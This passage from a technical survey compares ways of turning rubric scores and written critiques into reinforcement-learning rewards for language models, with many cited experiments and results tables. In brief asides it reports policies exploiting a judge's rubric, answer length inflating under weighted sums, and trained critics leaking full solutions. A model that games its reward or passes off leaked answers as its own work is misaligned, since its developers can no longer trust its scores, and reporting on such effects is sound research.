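The *covariance* on the right is positive if the policy's current responses that score well on the criterion also tend to have high totals, and negative if they tend to have low totals. A criterion therefore improves when this covariance is positive.

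Suppose answers earn one point each for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and a policy writes two kinds of answer equally often. One kind is correct but long and hard to follow, so it scores 1. The other is wrong but short and clear, so it scores 2. The average total is 1.5, and correct answers score half a point below it. The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.25. After a step with $\eta = 0.1$, the share of correct answers falls from 50% to about 47.5%, and it keeps falling with every further step. If accuracy counted for 3 points, correct answers would score 3 and wrong ones 2, so the share of correct answers would rise.

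For a weighted sum, the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

A criterion's own term in the weighted reward pushes its score up, because its covariance with itself is its variance. Its score falls when the weighted sum of its covariances with the other criteria is negative enough to outweigh that effect. The covariances depend on what the policy writes, so they change during training, and a score that rose at first can start to fall.

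Liu and colleagues' experiment shows a limit of the rule. With two pass/fail criteria of equal weight, a response that meets the first has a total of at least 1, and a response that fails it has at most 1. The covariance therefore can't be negative, and accuracy should never fall. Yet when they trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with such rewards, correctness dropped early on, while the model was learning to be brief. The idealised update adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of brevity learned on easy problems probably carries over to problems that need more work.

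Lu and Jiang turned their rule into a method that tracks the covariance between each criterion and the actual update, and raises a criterion's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With Qwen3-1.7B, all three covariances stayed positive, and the weight on accuracy grew fastest. The trained model had the highest accuracy in the comparison and was competitive on conciseness. On the other two models, a rival method was sometimes slightly more accurate but did worse on conciseness and clarity. The developer still has to choose the targets, and Lu and Jiang set a higher one for accuracy (0.15) than for conciseness and clarity (0.08).

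### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight continues to reward a criterion after the policy has mastered it. GDPO can make this worse by inflating the small differences that remain, which may be only grading noise. He et al. give an example in which differences of 0.05 on a nearly mastered criterion become advantages of ±1.41, enough to reverse the order of two responses.

The proposed remedy, SAW, sets each criterion's weight in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean. For a pass/fail criterion, that ratio is about 0.23 when 95% of responses pass and about 4.4 when 5% do. SAW therefore shifts weight toward criteria that few responses pass, whereas GDPO treats the two cases alike. In the tool-calling tests, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with the smaller model but only from 36.3% to 36.4% with the larger. Added to GDPO, it raised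 accuracy by 0.2 points with the smaller model and 1.0 point with the larger. On summaries of Reddit posts, which a judge scored out of 20, it raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8 and GDPO's from 18.8 to 19.1. The gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to the training time.

Rescaling criteria can make rankings worse even when a developer knows the right answers. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges whose score reflects how much more probable "yes" is than "no". Such a judge scores passes far above failures on some criteria and only slightly above them on others. In one dataset, this gap averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had very unequal influence. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gap. They expected this to improve rankings, but the share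 of groups in which the reward put every response in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

This is partly because stretching a narrow gap also stretches the noise around it, much as GDPO does with a mastered criterion. Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores so that no single criterion can decide a comparison, and this gave the best rankings of the methods they compared. They also describe an existing approach that ignores the size of the scores and combines only each criterion's ranking of the group.

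Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, ran the broadest comparison of ways to combine rubric scores. In their method, a judge scores each response alongside every other response in its group. The response with the higher weighted total gains a point and the other loses one, or two points each if the margin is large. After each round, the method estimates how fully the better responses satisfy each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly the square of the shortfall from 1. This reduces the weight to about a quarter for a criterion that is 50% satisfied and about a hundredth for one that is 90% satisfied. The method then scales the weights back up to their original sum.

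The table shows average scores across six benchmarks of writing, conversation, science and health. "Veto" applies hard rules that can override the other scores, and "minimum" focuses on the criterion with the lowest score.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
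| Sum, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Huang and colleagues report that Focal Reward beat the best fixed method in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark when it started from GPT-4o's weights. When it started from equal weights, it did so in 17. In the other, a benchmark with Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly below both plain sums. The better version's average was 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the best fixed method's, depending on model size.

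More surprisingly, veto and minimum both did worse than a plain sum on average with every model, even though they address the standard complaint about weighted sums, that easy criteria can make up for a serious failure. This is probably because they ignore most of the rubric whenever one criterion fails, so the policy gets little credit for partial progress. Conditioning worked well for Liu and colleagues with one reliable check of correctness, but a rubric has many criteria, and a judge that wrongly fails one of them can erase the credit for everything else the response did well.

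Adaptive weights can also drift away from the developer's priorities. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against this by sorting criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication (something a response must avoid), and limiting the factor by which any weight can change. The limit is the smallest ratio between the base weights of neighbouring classes. This doesn't quite guarantee that the classes stay in order. With base weights of 1 and 2, each weight can at most double or halve, so the two can still change places if they move in opposite directions.

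Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, avoids weighing some criteria against each other at all. Lan sorted the HealthBench criteria into five classes, such as accuracy, completeness and communication quality, and trained on one class at a time. Within a class the reward is still a weighted sum. Tested on 1,000 held-out conversations, the method beat the usual total at all four model sizes:

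| Model | Total over all criteria | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each training step also took roughly half as long. Lan's explanation is that averaging over classes evens out the differences between responses. Across 16 responses to the same prompt, the variance of the total was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. But the algorithm in these runs divides by the standard deviation, which puts the advantages on the same scale whatever the variance. Lower variance would weaken the signal only if the noise in the grades didn't shrink too, and averaging over more criteria usually reduces noise. A simpler explanation is that a response's advantage on accuracy no longer depends on how complete or well written it was, which makes it easier for the policy to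 learn what accuracy requires.

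## Experiments that compare rubrics with a single overall grade

Every method for combining scores starts from a list of criteria. A developer could instead ask the judge for one overall grade, which is simpler and cheaper. Comparing the two doesn't always show whether splitting quality into criteria helps, because a rubric often also gives the judge information it wouldn't otherwise have, and that information could explain a better result.

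### How Rubrics as Rewards works

Gunjal and colleagues, whose medical dataset supplied the bicarbonate example, give a language model a question and a reference answer and have it write the rubric. They instruct it to write 7 to 20 criteria, make each one clear enough for a non-expert to check, and label each as essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

The judge can turn the rubric into a reward in two ways. *Explicit aggregation* is the method from the bicarbonate example, with a separate verdict on each criterion:

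$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, 1 or 0, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the response alongside the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1:

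$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=f_\phi\bigl(x,y,\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\bigr)$$

The function $f_\phi$ is the judge, and $d_j$ is the text of criterion $j$ with its label. No formula sets the trade-offs between criteria, so the judge weighs them again for each response.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt. The judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

### What the judge had read

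For their most informative experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge read besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In all five conditions, the judge gave the policy a single grade from 1 to 10. The 12-point gain from the best rubric therefore came from a better-informed judge, not from a reward format that could carry more information. Another policy, trained to imitate the full text of expert answers, scored only 20.4%.

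The 12-point difference reflects both the rubric and the reference answer, because the best rubric draws on the reference answer and the plain grade doesn't. Adding a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 points with them.

Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric variant outperformed grading with a reference answer by 0.3 points, which is far too small to support their claim that even this variant was significantly better. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% intervals of about ±2 points for scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Gunjal and colleagues also had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, so one of them did worse than grading with a reference. What appear to be two runs of the same recipe scored 35.9% and 37.2%, a larger gap than the 1.1-point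 lead of model-written rubrics over human ones, so that lead is also within the noise.

Most of the 8.1-point gain doesn't depend on using a rubric writer with more medical knowledge than the judge. When the judge, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the rubrics itself, the policy still scored 32.7%.

The plain-grade judge was also at a disadvantage because it was told to begin its reply with the grade, before it could reason. Writing a rubric in advance does some of that reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites an evaluation in which rubrics made judges only marginally more accurate and took more than eight times as much computation. Judges that reasoned before answering were about ten points more accurate than judges that did not. A reasoning judge without a rubric might have closed much of the gap in Gunjal and colleagues'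 experiment, but they didn't test one.

Their test also suited rubrics, because HealthBench scores responses against written criteria. In addition, gpt-4o-mini both graded responses during training and scored them on the test. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, avoids both problems. A policy trained with rubrics and overall grades scored up to 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than one trained on plain grades.

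Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly, using about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and a worse version of each made by a model. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. This supports the view that rubrics inform the judge, but the effect on training varied. Rubrics raised the policy's score by 2.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 4.7 points with four different judges.

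### A weighted sum or an overall grade

Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from implicit aggregation, which produces a single overall grade, and they call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle. But the overall grade can carry less information, at most 3.3 bits compared with 5.1 for the bicarbonate rubric's weighted sum.

The advantage of an overall grade is that the judge can combine the criteria in ways a weighted sum can't. In the bicarbonate example, the weighted sum gave the dangerous answer about a third of the points, but the judge can decide that a dangerous dose makes correct arithmetic nearly worthless.

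Both kinds of aggregation give GRPO a single number, so these experiments show that one scalar reward works better than another. Chen and colleagues argue that rubric rewards are better than scalar rewards because they preserve feedback on each dimension of quality. The judge's notes may preserve that feedback, but GRPO receives only the number.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the two kinds of aggregation in a clinical model after 200 training steps, using two versions of HealthBench:

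| Test | Scoring | Weighted sum | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Unadjusted | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| | Adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | Unadjusted | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| | Adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

The model trained on the weighted sum came to write answers about twice as long as those of the model trained on overall grades. Its answers also met more of the positive criteria in the training rubrics, 89.6% against 72.9%. The developers chose the overall grade. They suggest that a weighted sum keeps rewarding every extra criterion met, whereas a judge's overall grade stops rising once additions no longer improve the judge's impression of the answer. The length adjustment matters a great deal here, and the size of the length penalty is itself a choice of weight.

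Overall grades don't reliably keep answers short either. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used overall grades throughout, and when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the judge, the share of responses that reached 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% afterwards.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts fixed and changed only the weights and the order in which the verdicts were combined. Neither change consistently improved the evaluations. The study did not train a policy, but its result suggests that the wording of the criteria usually matters more than the arithmetic. Using an overall grade changes more than the arithmetic, because the judge considers all the criteria together and gives no separate verdicts.

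### Checklists for everyday requests

The medical experiments relied heavily on reference answers, which most everyday requests don't have. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked without reference answers, using 130,000 instructions from WildChat.

The researchers first had small models write responses of varying quality to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read the responses, listed the ways they could fail, and gave each item on the resulting checklist a weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored new responses on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

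Viswanathan and colleagues trained the policy with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. The weighted total determined which response was better, but the size of the difference didn't affect the update, so the policy received even less information than a grade from 1 to 10 would provide. They also used the individual scores to select training data, keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on at least one item.

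This comparison is better controlled than the medical one because the same judge gave the plain grades, which were also averaged over 25 samples. The table includes Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Plain grade | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
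| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows specific requirements. The last two compare its general answers with another model's, and their scores are adjusted for style or length. Checklists scored higher than plain grades on all five. Programs account for only part of this advantage, since a version without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

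The paper's title is too strong, because Skywork did better on both general tests. Training with checklists helped most on InFoBench and FollowBench, which resemble checklists. On IFEval, the gain over the model before checklist training was only 1.3 points. IFEval uses programs to check constraints such as length and required words, so no judge can favour the trained model. With a base model that had received no instruction training, checklists scored 51.7 on FollowBench, compared with 55.8 for imitating WildChat conversations.

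An example from the paper shows that a plain grade can miss a bad translation. The prompt asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. One response was correct, and another contained fragments of several languages. The judge gave both 100 out of 100 without a checklist, but when it used one, it gave the correct response 95.2 and the other 0.

Still, a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. On RewardBench, Skywork identified the better response more often than the checklists did (89.9% against 80.7% on difficult conversations), but training with Skywork produced the weaker model on all three instruction-following tests. Gunjal and colleagues' judge experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about training.

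### Generic and prompt-specific criteria

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, so a developer might prefer one list of criteria for all prompts. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with four equally weighted generic criteria: correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. The list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the list missing requirements and mistakes particular to each question.

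Chen and colleagues' survey cites a theorem by Gupta and colleagues that seems to support this explanation. For any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible measure of true quality is uncorrelated with the list's scores. The survey uses the theorem first to argue against scalar rewards and later to describe a limit of rubrics, but it applies to fixed lists whether or not anyone adds up the scores. The theorem shows only that such a measure exists, so a generic list may still work well for the tasks a developer cares about.

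*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, found a much less consistent advantage. It used a language model to turn web documents into about 100,000 questions in ten fields, each with a reference answer and a weighted rubric averaging 11 criteria. It then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these questions with four rewards, using explicit aggregation for the prompt-specific rubrics. The last column is calculated from the paper's published scores.

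| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grade | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Similarity to reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| Generic rubric | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Prompt-specific rubric | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Prompt-specific rubrics have the highest average only because of IFEval. Without it, the generic rubric leads and all four rewards are within 0.8 points of each other. The IFEval result is credible because programs check the responses. It is also plausible, because one prompt might ask for three paragraphs and another for no commas, which a generic criterion like "clarity" doesn't cover.

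After training on the ARES questions, prompt-specific rubrics came last on HealthBench, behind even the plain grade, but they came first in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Several differences could explain this. Only 14% of the ARES questions were medical, while Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own prompts. The ARES rubrics used a weighted sum, and the policies and judges also differed. Li, Bao and colleagues suggest that HealthBench rewards answers that cover the same content as a good reference answer. The benefit of prompt-specific rubrics on HealthBench doesn't automatically carry over to a new training set.

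### How much depends on the judge and the rubric

Liu, Harrington and colleagues reused Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics to train Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges. The untrained model scored 25.7% on the English part of HealthBench, and the trained models scored between 29.6% and 33.9%. That 4.3-point range is about as large as the 4.2-point advantage of the best rubric over a reference answer in the original experiment. The study confirms that training with these rubrics works on another model, but it did not compare them with a single overall grade.

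The best single judge, gpt-4o-mini, also graded the test, so Liu, Harrington and colleagues regraded the responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company. The ranking of the policies stayed similar.

They then improved the reward by combining two judges. Each judge gives a grade from 1 to 5, and its weight depends on how certain it is, measured by the probabilities it assigns to the five grades:

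$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1+\text{variance}}$$

A judge that puts all its probability on a grade of 3 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 also has an average grade of 3, but its variance is 1, so its weight is 0.5. If the two judges' grades differ by more than 1.2, the response gets an advantage of zero and doesn't affect the update.

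With this reward the policy scored 36.4%, against 33.9% with the best single judge. The reward was still one number, so combining the judges probably helped by making that number more reliable. Simply averaging two judges' grades did not help. The researchers chose the cut-off for disagreement using 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, and the result was very sensitive to it. With another pair of judges, discarding 5% of responses gave 33.0%, while discarding 2% gave 27.3%. Such large differences suggest that the training runs vary a lot. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain was not statistically significant.

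Rubrics can also mislead a judge. According to Chen and colleagues, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses, from 55.6% to 42.9%. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes such problems to rubrics that miss important qualities, repeat themselves or favour the wrong response. In that paper, splitting broad criteria into finer ones and removing redundant or misleading ones improved accuracy on JudgeBench by up to 17.7 points.

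*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives an example of how a plausible criterion can go wrong. A user summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric that takes the request literally rewards a list of beginner's vocabulary and gives the judge a reason to ignore the user's fluency, which a judge without a rubric might have noticed. The experts who wrote that project's rubrics therefore first described what the user wanted and why.

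Written criteria may be unable to capture some kinds of quality. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the expected quality ranking, while pairwise comparisons of responses had a correlation of 0.91. They also report a training method that writes criteria for each pair of responses. In tests, its gains appeared to come from comparing the responses rather than from the content of the criteria.

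Results from small training runs can easily look better than they are. In *Autorubric* (2026), a rubric reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts. The researchers had used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, and their check with a different judge was inconclusive. Studies of rubric exploitation examine whether a policy has learned to satisfy one judge's peculiarities.

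### Mixing rubrics with verifiable rewards

Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. Chen and colleagues describe one study in which using verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Developers can also give the same response both rewards.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts at the investment company Vanguard graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: preserving the user's intent, keeping important names and details, being specific, and being well formed. The total reward is

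$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}},$$

where $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ is an automatic score for how many passages containing the answer the search finds and how high they rank, reduced if the query is unfaithful or badly formed.

| Reward | Answer found in top three results | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | |
| Pass/fail retrieval | 68.0% | 6.5% |
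| Graded retrieval | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval plus rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 44–45% |

The last column shows the share of groups in which rewards differed, which GRPO needs in order to learn. Graded retrieval scores increased that share sixfold, but searching with the rewritten queries worked only as well as searching with the user's original question. Adding the rubric hardly changed the share, yet it improved the search by about two points. The experts' criteria therefore probably helped by favouring better queries, not by breaking ties between rewards. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 6%, but that is relative to the pass/fail reward, which produced a rewriter that did worse than no rewriting.

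The experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it is a weak test of the specialised financial work that motivated it. Its evaluation is more independent than most because, besides counting successful searches, the researchers had the final answers graded by two judges that had no part in the training and did not see the rubric. With three search results per question, the judges' average grade rose from 0.743 to 0.755. Search scores varied by less than half a point whether the rubric had 15%, 30% or 45% of the total weight.

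## Experiments that train on written feedback

Ordinary GRPO discards a judge's written explanation, but developers can train on it in several ways. One is to have the policy revise its answer using the critique, then train it on the revision. Another is to pair each response with the comment it received, train on the pairs, and later prompt the model for a response that would receive a positive comment. Developers can also use an expert's comments to improve a reward model and continue training with scores.

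### Learning from revisions and critiques

A policy can often correct a mistake once a critique points it out. But users want a good answer the first time, and most won't write a critique to get one. When Song and colleagues rewarded a policy for both its first attempt and its revision, the revisions improved but the first attempts usually gained little. They tested two ways to improve the first attempts.

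One remedy trains the policy on its own revisions. The policy answers a prompt $x_0$, a critic comments on the answer, and the policy writes a revision $y_1$ with both in view. The update then changes the probability of that revision as an answer to the original prompt alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\big]$$

Here $R(y_1)$ is the revision's score and $b$ is the average score of the first attempts. According to Tayal and colleagues, early work simply trained models to imitate revised answers. Song and colleagues' version also learns from bad revisions, which get a negative multiplier. In their tests, this worked better than imitating only the correct revisions.

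How much the policy learns from a revision depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and critiques lead to correct revisions of the other three. If the baseline is the revisions' own average reward, each revision has an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from it, whereas the first attempts' average of 0.25 gives each revision an advantage of +0.75.

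The formula is deliberately inexact. The policy wrote the revision after seeing the critique, so the revision isn't a fair sample of what it would write without one. The exact correction multiplies each update by the revision's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. Such ratios vary so much that training became unstable even when the researchers capped them, so they left the correction out.

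The other remedy, *feedback modelling*, trains the policy to predict the critique $c$ that its response $y$ received, using the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

The policy is trained to predict every token of the critique, even if the response scored zero, which also gives it practice at criticising itself. Song and colleagues let a policy trained this way critique and revise its own answers for up to five rounds. Its accuracy rose further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

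Both remedies are additions to ordinary reward training, so neither does without the scalar reward.

### The cost of rare successes

Critiques should help most when the policy hardly ever succeeds, and Song and colleagues give a short proof of why. With pass/fail rewards and no baseline, only successful rollouts contribute to the gradient. Let $\varepsilon$ be the pass rate and $g$ the value of one component of the gradient on a successful rollout. Averaged over all rollouts, the contribution is $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[g]$ and its mean square is $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, where both expectations are over successes. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

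$$\frac{\varepsilon\,|\mathbb{E}[g]|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of rollouts needed for a reliable estimate grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ are needed. Estimating even one component takes around 20 rollouts at a 5% pass rate and around 1,000 at 0.1%.

The proof assumes a fixed policy, so it describes the start of training. Once the pass rate rises, each success takes fewer attempts on average. Song and colleagues also show, in a simplified model, that predicting critiques changes parts of the policy's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. They don't prove that these changes raise the reward.

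### Large gains on puzzles, small ones on mathematics

These experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows its scores on a first attempt, without any critique. "Two-attempt GRPO" is the policy that read critiques during training but learned only from the rewards. The puzzle and mathematics scores are the fraction of problems answered correctly, and LitBench, a test of story writing, is scored from 1 to 10.

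| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Two-attempt GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shortest Path | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| MATH500 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver must work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. Accuracy on these puzzles was more than double that of GRPO. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the gain was only two to four points, or four to eight with a different set of training problems. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques speed up learning most when the training and test problems are alike, as they are for the puzzles.

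Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim that reading critiques isn't enough. Two-attempt GRPO reached 0.95 without either remedy, while ordinary GRPO reached 0.13. The untrained model solved about one problem in a thousand, so ordinary GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. Critiques probably helped the model succeed on the second attempt, and the skill carried over to the first. This didn't happen with the other two puzzles.

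The most important test replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the policy's previous answer was correct. The policy still got a second attempt and trained on its revisions, but it did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 than with full critiques. The extra attempt therefore can't account for the whole gain, and the content of the critiques also mattered.

### A much larger critic

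The critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion. Some of the gain may therefore come from a large model teaching a small one, and solutions written by the large model could work just as well as critiques. The test with "correct" and "incorrect" can't rule this out, because it removes the large model's knowledge along with its words. The GRPO policy also lacked that knowledge. A fairer comparison would include a critic of the learner's own size, or a learner that imitated the large model's solutions.

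A critique can come close to giving the learner the solution, as one published example shows. The learner had to find a path through a grid and answered that no path existed. (Under ordinary GRPO, the policy got stuck giving that answer to every grid.) The critique identified a move that was open after all, then listed every square on a correct route to the destination. The learner's revision followed that route.

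*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) uses GRPO to train a critic, with a reward for the learner's eventual success. A 4-billion-parameter critic trained this way raised the success rate of a learner of the same size by 25 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. So a critic needn't be bigger than the learner, at least if it has been trained as a critic. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic can learn to write out the whole solution for the learner to copy, because a reward for success doesn't distinguish good advice from a leaked answer.

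In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter critic comment on the answers of a larger, 14-billion-parameter learner. The learner then trained to predict tokens as if it had seen the critique. Its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a second experiment with smaller models, accuracy on a set of only 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

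A weaker critic can't have been passing on a stronger model's skills. However, the researchers kept a critique only if it led to a correct revision, so some of the training signal came from the correctness check. They also found that a bad critique can look helpful. On IFEval, the untrained learner solved 77.8% of the prompts in at least one of 16 tries without revision, and 90.8% when it revised its answers using ordinary critiques. It still solved 88.0% when the researchers used, where they could find one, a critique that had spoiled a correct answer. Most of the improvement seems to come from revising at all.

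Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured the effect of retries directly. They had 13 open models act as students and teachers on four kinds of problem, with up to ten attempts each and no training. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 21 points when students tried again without feedback, 25 when they critiqued themselves, and 37 with the best teacher for each student. Across the four kinds of problem, the best teachers raised final accuracy by 9 to 17 points more than retries did, though that figure is slightly inflated because the best teachers were picked after seeing the results. A capable teacher still adds much more to a retry than self-critique, which adds little, so the size of Song and colleagues' critic probably did matter.

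### Using failures when every score is zero

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback to provide a training signal when every response in a group fails, a case in which GRPO otherwise learns nothing. Its method, GOLF, combines the failed responses to a prompt and a critique of each into a single new prompt, from which the policy generates another set of responses. If the original group contained no success and the new set does, GOLF replaces a randomly chosen failure in the original group with one of the new successes.

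In a group of eight, that one replacement raises the average score from 0 to 0.125. GOLF doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the new response gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. A group that would have contributed nothing to training now makes the policy more likely to produce an answer that works. Adding a revision to every group, including those that already had successes, gave worse results, as did simply training the policy to imitate the revisions.

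On six measures of writing and conversation, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 50.2 after training with GOLF. It averaged 40.9 after an earlier method that revises each failed response using only the critique of that response, and 40.1 after training on rubric-based grades. Much of the lead comes from one outlying score, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate, where GOLF reached 69.7% and no other method exceeded 43.3%. Without that measure, GOLF led by 5.4 points. With Qwen3-8B, it led the best alternative by only 2.2 points.

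Huang, Cheng and colleagues also report that GOLF needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps to match the final performance of GRPO with pairwise grades. But each GOLF step generates a second group of responses for every prompt, so most of the saving disappears when measured by the number of responses generated.

The critic was the same 235-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues used, and for mathematics it could also see the correct answer. The programming experiment is more informative because its feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which come from running the code. GOLF solved 47.7% of the held-out programming problems, and GRPO solved 44.1%. Written feedback can therefore help without a stronger model to write it, though the gain was modest.

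Removing the critiques reduced performance on open-ended tasks by 18.9%, and removing the other failed attempts reduced it by 12.2%. On mathematics, removing the critiques reduced performance by 4.9% and removing the other failed attempts reduced it by 6.6%, so the policy apparently learned at least as much from comparing several of its own wrong solutions as from critiques of them.

### Asking for a response that earns praise

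Luo and colleagues train a *feedback-conditional policy* on responses paired with the comments they received, without having the policy revise anything. Bad responses are still useful training data because their comments mark them as bad. In effect, every response gets an advantage of 1, and the comments distinguish good responses from bad ones.

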